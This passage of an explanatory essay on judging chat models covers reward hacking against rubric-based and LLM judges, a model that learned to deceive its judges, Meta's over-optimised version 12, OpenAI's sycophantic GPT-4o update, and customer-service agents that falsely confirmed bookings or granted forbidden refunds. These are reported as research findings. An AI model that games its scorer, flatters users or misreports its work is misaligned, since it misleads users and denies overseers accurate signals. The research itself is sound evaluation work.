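These experiments used reward models, but prompted judges fail in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which was not used in training, checked the judge's grading.

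Before training on the medical questions began, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited from one checkpoint to the next, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so anyone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training early.

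Training with a stronger judge didn't make up for a poor rubric. Other judges that had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, so the model could raise its score by including more of them.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies when such a failure begins by giving a judge a known bias, a score bonus for a chosen feature such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The two scores began to diverge between steps 68 and 478 of training, and sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers from the start. If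 this pattern holds generally, a judge's preference for length or warmth may be especially easy for training to exploit, because good answers often have those qualities too.

A second judge may miss the problem. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7% on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% for the model trained without it. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by an LLM, the model trained with the bonus did slightly better, at 10.5% against 8.5%.

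Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report a more extreme case. They trained small judges to imitate a large one, then trained chat models on the small judges' scores. Some of the small judges scored without reasoning first, and the largest of these agreed with the large judge at an alpha of 0.88. Yet the large judge's scores eventually fell for every chat model trained on a judge that didn't reason. Bigger judges delayed the decline, but neither rubrics nor a penalty for moving far from the original model prevented it.

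When the researchers read the answers of one small chat model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of writing better. The large judge's scores had kept rising, so the problem had seemed solved, and the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Developers can also game LLM judges deliberately, so a high published score is weaker evidence when the judge was known in advance.

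### Version 12 of Meta's social chat model

In Meta's best-documented failure, the scorer was a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, not a prompted judge. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on what Nie and colleagues call the user signal, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on the internal signal. In the A/B test, engagement breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The interval for depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so the fall may have been tiny, but the large predicted gain didn't appear.

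The paper describes the two signals inconsistently. In the text, they are win rates on two sets of prompts, one from user traffic and one from internal traffic, but in a figure caption they come from two reward models, each trained on one of those kinds of traffic. If the text is right, version 12 had learned something that raised its score on user prompts and lowered it on internal ones, and testing on a different set of prompts exposed the problem. If the caption is right, the two reward models gave version 12 conflicting scores, which is a reason to keep a second reward model.

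Nie and colleagues conclude that they had trained too hard on the reward model and pushed the chat model towards replies on which its scores were unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, try to stay below 65%, and treat a wide gap between the signals as an alarm. The published record gives only limited support for these rules:

| Version | Win rate, user signal | Win rate, internal signal | Gap (points) | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
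|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | +2.5 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | −5.8 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | −2.1 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +2.8 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +27.0 | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +1.5 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +10.8 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.4 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Versions 11, 12 and 14 exceeded 65% on the user signal. A strict limit at that level would have stopped version 12, but it would also have blocked versions 11 and 14, which were among the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 did so only on a second reward model, where it scored 64.0%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the limit as 70%.

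The gap between the signals separates version 12 from the others much better, since no other version had a gap of more than 11 points. But with only one failed version, this could easily be a coincidence. A measure unrelated to success would still be highest or lowest for the failed version one time in four. Meta tracked more than a dozen measures, so a few would probably do so by chance.

Across the eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on the user signal and the change in depth is only 0.11, but it rises to 0.55 without version 12. This could mean that the score was informative until Meta trained too hard on it, but with so few versions there are many other possible explanations. Meta could have tested for overfitting by repeating version 12's training with less optimisation against the reward model, but Nie and colleagues report no such run.

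Meta's percentages don't apply to prompted judges, because a win rate of 65% can mean a large improvement with one scorer and a small one with another, depending on how each treats close cases. The warning about divergence applies more widely, because Mahmoud and Wang and their colleagues also detected failures with prompted judges from a widening gap between the training score and an independent one. If the reward model and a judge not used in training both give higher scores to enthusiastic replies, training on the reward model will inflate the judge's scores too.

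### Training on users' reactions

Nie and colleagues also decided against using scores based on users' own behaviour, their predictions of continuation and thumbs-up, directly in reinforcement learning. They feared that training would exploit distortions in those signals, such as the clustering of thumbs-up ratings around warm goodbyes. They also cite the failure of version 12, though they don't say whether that version was trained on these signals.

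Instead, they use the predictions in *rejection sampling*. A model writes several replies to each prompt, the scorers rank them, and the best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This still optimises for the score, but it probably leaves less room for exploiting the scorer, because each round can choose only among replies that existing models have written.

Another Meta team did train directly on a predicted user reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI assistant would get a "love" reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. The team first tested the classifier on ten models not trained to attract such reactions. Each model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with its live rate of love reactions. With only ten models,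 the 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

The team then added the predicted reaction to its existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. Helpfulness scores fell, and fell further with the larger weight. When the team optimized too strongly for this reward, the model repeated affectionate goodbyes.

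The classifier still predicted the direction of change after the team trained on it, so premise 5 held for love reactions. The premise was less secure for satisfaction, because a model can get more love reactions by saying goodbye fondly without meeting users' needs any better. In an A/B test that counted only love reactions, the version with the larger weight would have clearly won.

### Remedies

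The simplest protection against luck is to choose a model on one set of prompts and measure its gain on another. Keeping evaluation prompts out of training, as Meta did, isn't enough if the team picks the best of many checkpoints on those same prompts. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Measuring a win rate to within one point takes about 9,600 comparisons.

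A reserved set of prompts remains useful only while the team rarely looks at it. If the team tries other candidates after a disappointing result, the reserved prompts have become part of the selection. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend fixing a shortlist before opening a separate pool of test items. They then split the pool repeatedly, each time using one part to decide how much weight each finalist gets and the other to measure the result.

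These precautions make the reported gain more accurate but don't necessarily produce a better model. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including statistical tests, and none reliably beat keeping whatever scored best.

If a scorer is systematically wrong, a developer needs a second judge that doesn't share its errors. Meta trained on its pointwise reward model and also checked the results with its pairwise one. The pairwise model missed the failure in version 12, giving that version a win rate of 66.8%. This may be because both reward models started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same preference data. A judge from another company that isn't given the training rubric would be a stronger check, but people still need to read a sample of the answers, as Liu and colleagues' results show.

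Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they train the scorer on what the current model writes. For example, Meta's reward models became accurate on new batches of annotators' choices only after training on some of them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with new labels before each, would raise the final true score by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes the constants stay the same from round to round. New labels also wouldn't remove errors due to luck.

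Developers who train on rubrics can revise them. *CARE* (2026) recommends updating the criteria during training as the model learns to exploit them, which is quicker than collecting new human feedback. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak criteria before training. It also describes a method that randomly drops some criteria at each step so that the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric.

An A/B test avoids the scorer's errors, but picking the winner still favors candidates that got lucky. In Meta's test of version 13, the margin of error on engagement depth was about 2.3 percentage points. If nine equally good candidates shared one control group in a test of that precision, the one with the highest result would look, on average, about 1.2 points better than it was. Running the winner against the control for a second week and reporting only that week's result would remove the overstatement.

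## Whether satisfied users are the right standard

Even a judge that predicted user satisfaction perfectly could lead a developer to release a worse model, because people are sometimes pleased with replies that mislead or harm them. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about a day.

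OpenAI had used three kinds of check before the launch:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | It recorded ratings, preferences and usage, which can all favour flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

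Testers were uneasy about the model, but its numbers were good. The company launched it because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

The offline evaluations missed the fault because they didn't test for it, so adding a test could fix them. The A/B test is harder to fix because it may have correctly shown that users liked the model. In that case, a larger A/B test would only have confirmed the result, and an LLM judge that accurately predicted users' ratings would have made the launch look even safer.

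People may also like flattery for a few days and then tire of it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It monitored user feedback, among other signals, before the rollback, which fits this explanation, but it published no figures from the A/B test or afterwards. Longer tests will catch flattery that users tire of, but no measure of satisfaction will catch flattery they continue to enjoy.

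Training on users' ratings probably contributed to the fault. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change looked beneficial by itself. Training may not be the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

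### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over faults in a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

Three months later, OpenAI reported using such a test in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests. The company scored replies to conversations resembling live traffic for sycophancy, and also used the score as a reward in training. The score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

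The offline and live results are unusually close. Training on the score made an offline gain likely, but the live gain indicates that the improvement carried over to real conversations. If OpenAI used a similar grader for both measurements, though, both results share its errors. They also measure how the model behaved rather than whether people preferred it.

According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI has since added tests for mental health and *emotional reliance*, in which a model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself. OpenAI also reports working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve replies to people in distress, and cutting the share of those replies that fell short of its standard by 65% to 80%.

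Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including emotional reliance but none called sycophancy. They forecast 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than the 12.6 under the previous model, but the live rate was 32.1. A method that regenerates one reply at a time may miss dependence that builds up over a long conversation.

Offline tests can also show a problem that live data don't confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers that August's update to ChatGPT, describes a test in which a language model played difficult users in long conversations. The share of replies about self-harm that met OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. Online experiments found no increase in replies that broke the policy, so OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This case differs from GPT-4o's because the online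 experiments measured harmful replies directly rather than signs that users were happy. The document has no separate section on sycophancy, but OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

### Satisfied customers whose tasks failed

People can also be satisfied because they don't know that the assistant has failed. In *GAUGE*, AI agents handled customer service for a shop and an airline. After each conversation, a mostly automatic check compared the company's database with what it should have contained. LLM judges closely matched a human panel's satisfaction ratings, but the panel didn't know the outcomes.

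The judges passed the usual test of validity by matching the panel. But the panel's ratings carried almost no information about whether the agent had done the job. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations the panel rated as satisfying, or 57.5%, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations the panel rated. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, which is compatible with no relation. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no more informative.

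An agent can confirm a flight change that it never made, and someone reading only the conversation can't tell. It can also grant a refund that the airline's rules forbid. This study counts that as a failure because the database ends up wrong, even though the customer is happy, so "failure" partly means failure by the company's standard.

*GAUGE* also compared two judge prompts on a much larger set of conversations. In one, the judge played a shopper and said how the conversation felt. In the other, it played a supervisor who could see the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, and who had to put company policy and the outcome first.

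| | Shopper prompt | Supervisor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks among all conversations | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Failed tasks among those the judge accepted | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Chance of scoring a success above a failure | 49% | 73% |

The supervisor prompt halved the failure rate among accepted conversations. The paper attributes the advantage to evidence, but the judge also answered a different question under each prompt, so the instructions may account for part of it. The failure rate also varied between comparisons. In a smaller one, 47.6% of the conversations that the supervisor prompt accepted had failed, rather than 20%.

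In another test, closer to a comparison between versions, the researchers weakened a single agent in stages, for example by limiting how many steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, while satisfaction scores stayed nearly flat. People still gave 4.6 out of 7 to a weakened variant that stopped in the middle of the task. The supervisor prompt's score fell from 0.54 to 0.21, but the prompt still overrated the worst agents. It favoured the worse agent in 31% of pairs with nearly equal success rates.

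The outcome affected neither the panel nor the simulated customers. A real traveller might be satisfied with a conversation but not after reaching the airport and finding no booking. The results therefore concern impressions at the end of a conversation, which is also when many products ask for a rating. *GAUGE* recommends that developers require both satisfaction and task completion before a release.

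### How people rate flattering answers

When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, no database shows who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read a reply to an invented conflict. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds.

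In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflict with it also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. For the invented conflicts, these figures were 62% and 28%.

These experiments measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised. It is also uncertain whether more participants should have apologised. For the invented conflicts, Cheng and colleagues relied on a Reddit community's verdict that the person was in the wrong, but for the real ones they had only the participant's account. Still, the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, so users had less information when deciding whether to apologise.

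More flattery doesn't always produce more satisfaction. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. The ordinary assistant had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41, and the objective one had the lowest, at 3.76. Users may have disliked the objective assistant's manner more than its honesty, since they also rated it lowest for respect. A developer may therefore be able to make a model more candid without making users less satisfied, if the model stays courteous.

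People sometimes rate a model lower for being right. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used chatbots that were high or low in sycophancy to work on problems. When the less sycophantic chatbot contradicted one participant's mistaken theory about the problem, the participant kept believing the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Participants' ratings of helpfulness and reliability generally didn't indicate which chatbot was sycophantic, and one person who did badly with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions.

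People recognise sycophancy much better when researchers ask about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) compared chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and people's ratings of their sycophancy differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. A developer could therefore ask users whether the assistant agreed with them too readily, as well as whether they were satisfied. But some users will recognise flattery and want it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' accounts of ChatGPT and found that some valued its validation as emotional support in hard times, while others lost motivation when they realised their confidence had rested on flattery.

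Sycophancy may affect users beyond the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used a neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The researchers note that the difference in satisfaction might instead be because discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot leaves people with a worse opinion of whoever they quarrelled with. Yet when 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, they favoured the sycophantic one.

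### The case for letting users decide

One view is that users' reactions are the final test of a chat model. Users know what they wanted and bear the consequences of the answer. A company that overrules them replaces their judgment with its own taste or its fear of bad publicity. Adults are free to choose flattering friends, and it isn't obvious why a company should stop them from choosing a flattering assistant. Users' reactions can also show that a developer is wrong, whereas a developer that judges its model only by its own rules can dismiss every complaint.

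Someone who thinks satisfied users are the right standard can accept most of the evidence above and reply that developers asked users too early or asked the wrong question. Developers could ask again a month later, or after telling users whether the task succeeded. They could also let users choose the model's manner. After the rollback, OpenAI argued that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised more ways to adjust it.

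Better surveys of users would still miss harm to people who never use the product. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister because a chatbot took his side, that harms her as well as him, and no measure of his satisfaction will include the harm to her. Better surveys would also miss errors that users never discover.

This view also gives little support to the engagement figures that companies often use in place of users' opinions. Li and colleagues, who built Meta's forecasting system, write that "Engagement is not user welfare". A person may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, they note, and a system tuned for engagement can reward needlessly long conversations. They therefore use their forecasts only to decide which candidates to test, and leave launch decisions to live experiments and human review. But those experiments also measure engagement,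 so the human reviewers have to notice when people use a model more but benefit less from it.

### The case for a written standard

Others would judge a model by a written standard of good behaviour, even when users' reactions disagree with it. OpenAI has such a document, the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. A written standard can protect people outside the conversation and cover facts that users can't check. It also stays the same when users' tastes shift, and if the developer publishes it, outsiders can criticise it, which they can't do with a reward model's numbers.

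A standard for model behavior can forbid what some users want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model shouldn't encourage an exclusive or dependent relationship with a user of any age. A lonely user might give the highest rating to a model that broke this rule.

One objection to using a written standard is that its writers can get it wrong. An overcautious standard, for example, produces refusals that help nobody. A judge can also misapply a sound standard. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's score for avoiding hateful content dropped from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The judge was therefore wrong to penalize translations that users would have been right to be satisfied with.

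### When a judge should disagree with users

If the written standard has the last word, a judge can be right to disagree with users. Suppose a model replies to 100 people who describe a quarrel, and the standard requires candour:

| | Users satisfied | Users dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Candid replies | 42 | 18 |
| Flattering replies | 36 | 4 |

A judge that applied the standard perfectly would pass all 60 candid replies and fail all 40 flattering ones, but it would agree with users on only 46 of the 100. A judge that passed every reply would agree with users on 78, but it would detect none of the flattery.

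The same thing can happen when comparing versions. If a new version flatters only 10 people in 100 and users react as before, the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, while satisfaction falls from 78% to 72%. The judge's score correctly measures the gain in candour, but anyone using it to forecast satisfaction would predict a rise instead of a fall.

Anyone who calls a judge valid should say what it is valid for. A developer who wants to forecast satisfaction should test the judge against users, and one who wants to enforce a standard should test it against people who understand the standard and can check the facts. Neither should report agreement with one group as evidence of agreement with the other.

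Disagreeing with users doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that answers at random will also disagree with them. Someone has to check the disputed cases with better evidence than either side had. OpenAI did this with a judge that searched the web for factual errors in GPT-5's answers. The judge agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, and when staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people had. For a reply about a quarrel, a developer often has nothing comparable to look up, so it has a much weaker case for claiming that its judge assesses the reply better than its users do.

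### Using both, with a rule for conflicts

A developer can also measure both satisfaction and compliance with a standard, and decide in advance what to do when they conflict. Take three invented versions of a model:

| Version | Satisfied users | Replies that break the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% |
| B | 76% | 4% |
| C | 72% | 3% |

The developer would choose A based on users' reactions alone and C based on the standard alone. If it rejects any version that breaks the standard in more than 5% of replies, then picks the most satisfying of the rest, it will choose B. Choosing B over A gives up four points of satisfaction to remove two thirds of the violations. Choosing C would give up four more to lower the violation rate by a single point.

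Combining the two figures into one score is riskier, because enough approval can offset any amount of bad behaviour. If the score subtracted only a quarter of a point of satisfaction for each point of violations, A would still beat B by 77 to 75. Something similar seems to have happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, where the new rewards outweighed the one that had restrained sycophancy. OpenAI's later promise to block launches even when A/B results are good works like the 5% limit, because popularity can't justify an exception.

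Strict limits also have a drawback, because a developer who runs many tests will sometimes get a false alarm about a harmless update. Staff will learn to ignore the alarms unless the developer adds a second step, such as fresh prompts or a live test that counts the bad behaviour directly, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5.6 update.

Users can still help enforce the standard under this arrangement by showing where to look for errors. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, had the new model answer them, and checked its claims. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but the share of replies with at least one error fell by only 3% because the new model made more claims.

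The evidence from flattery and failed tasks favours this mixed approach for advice, factual questions and work done on the user's behalf. Users' opinions deserve more weight for jokes, stories and role-play, which people use mostly for enjoyment. But users also tell a social chat model about quarrels and loneliness, so its developer can't rely on enjoyment alone. Experiments can measure how much a stricter limit would reduce satisfaction, but they can't determine how large a reduction is worth accepting. OpenAI has not said how many testers would have to be uneasy about a popular model before it would stop that model.
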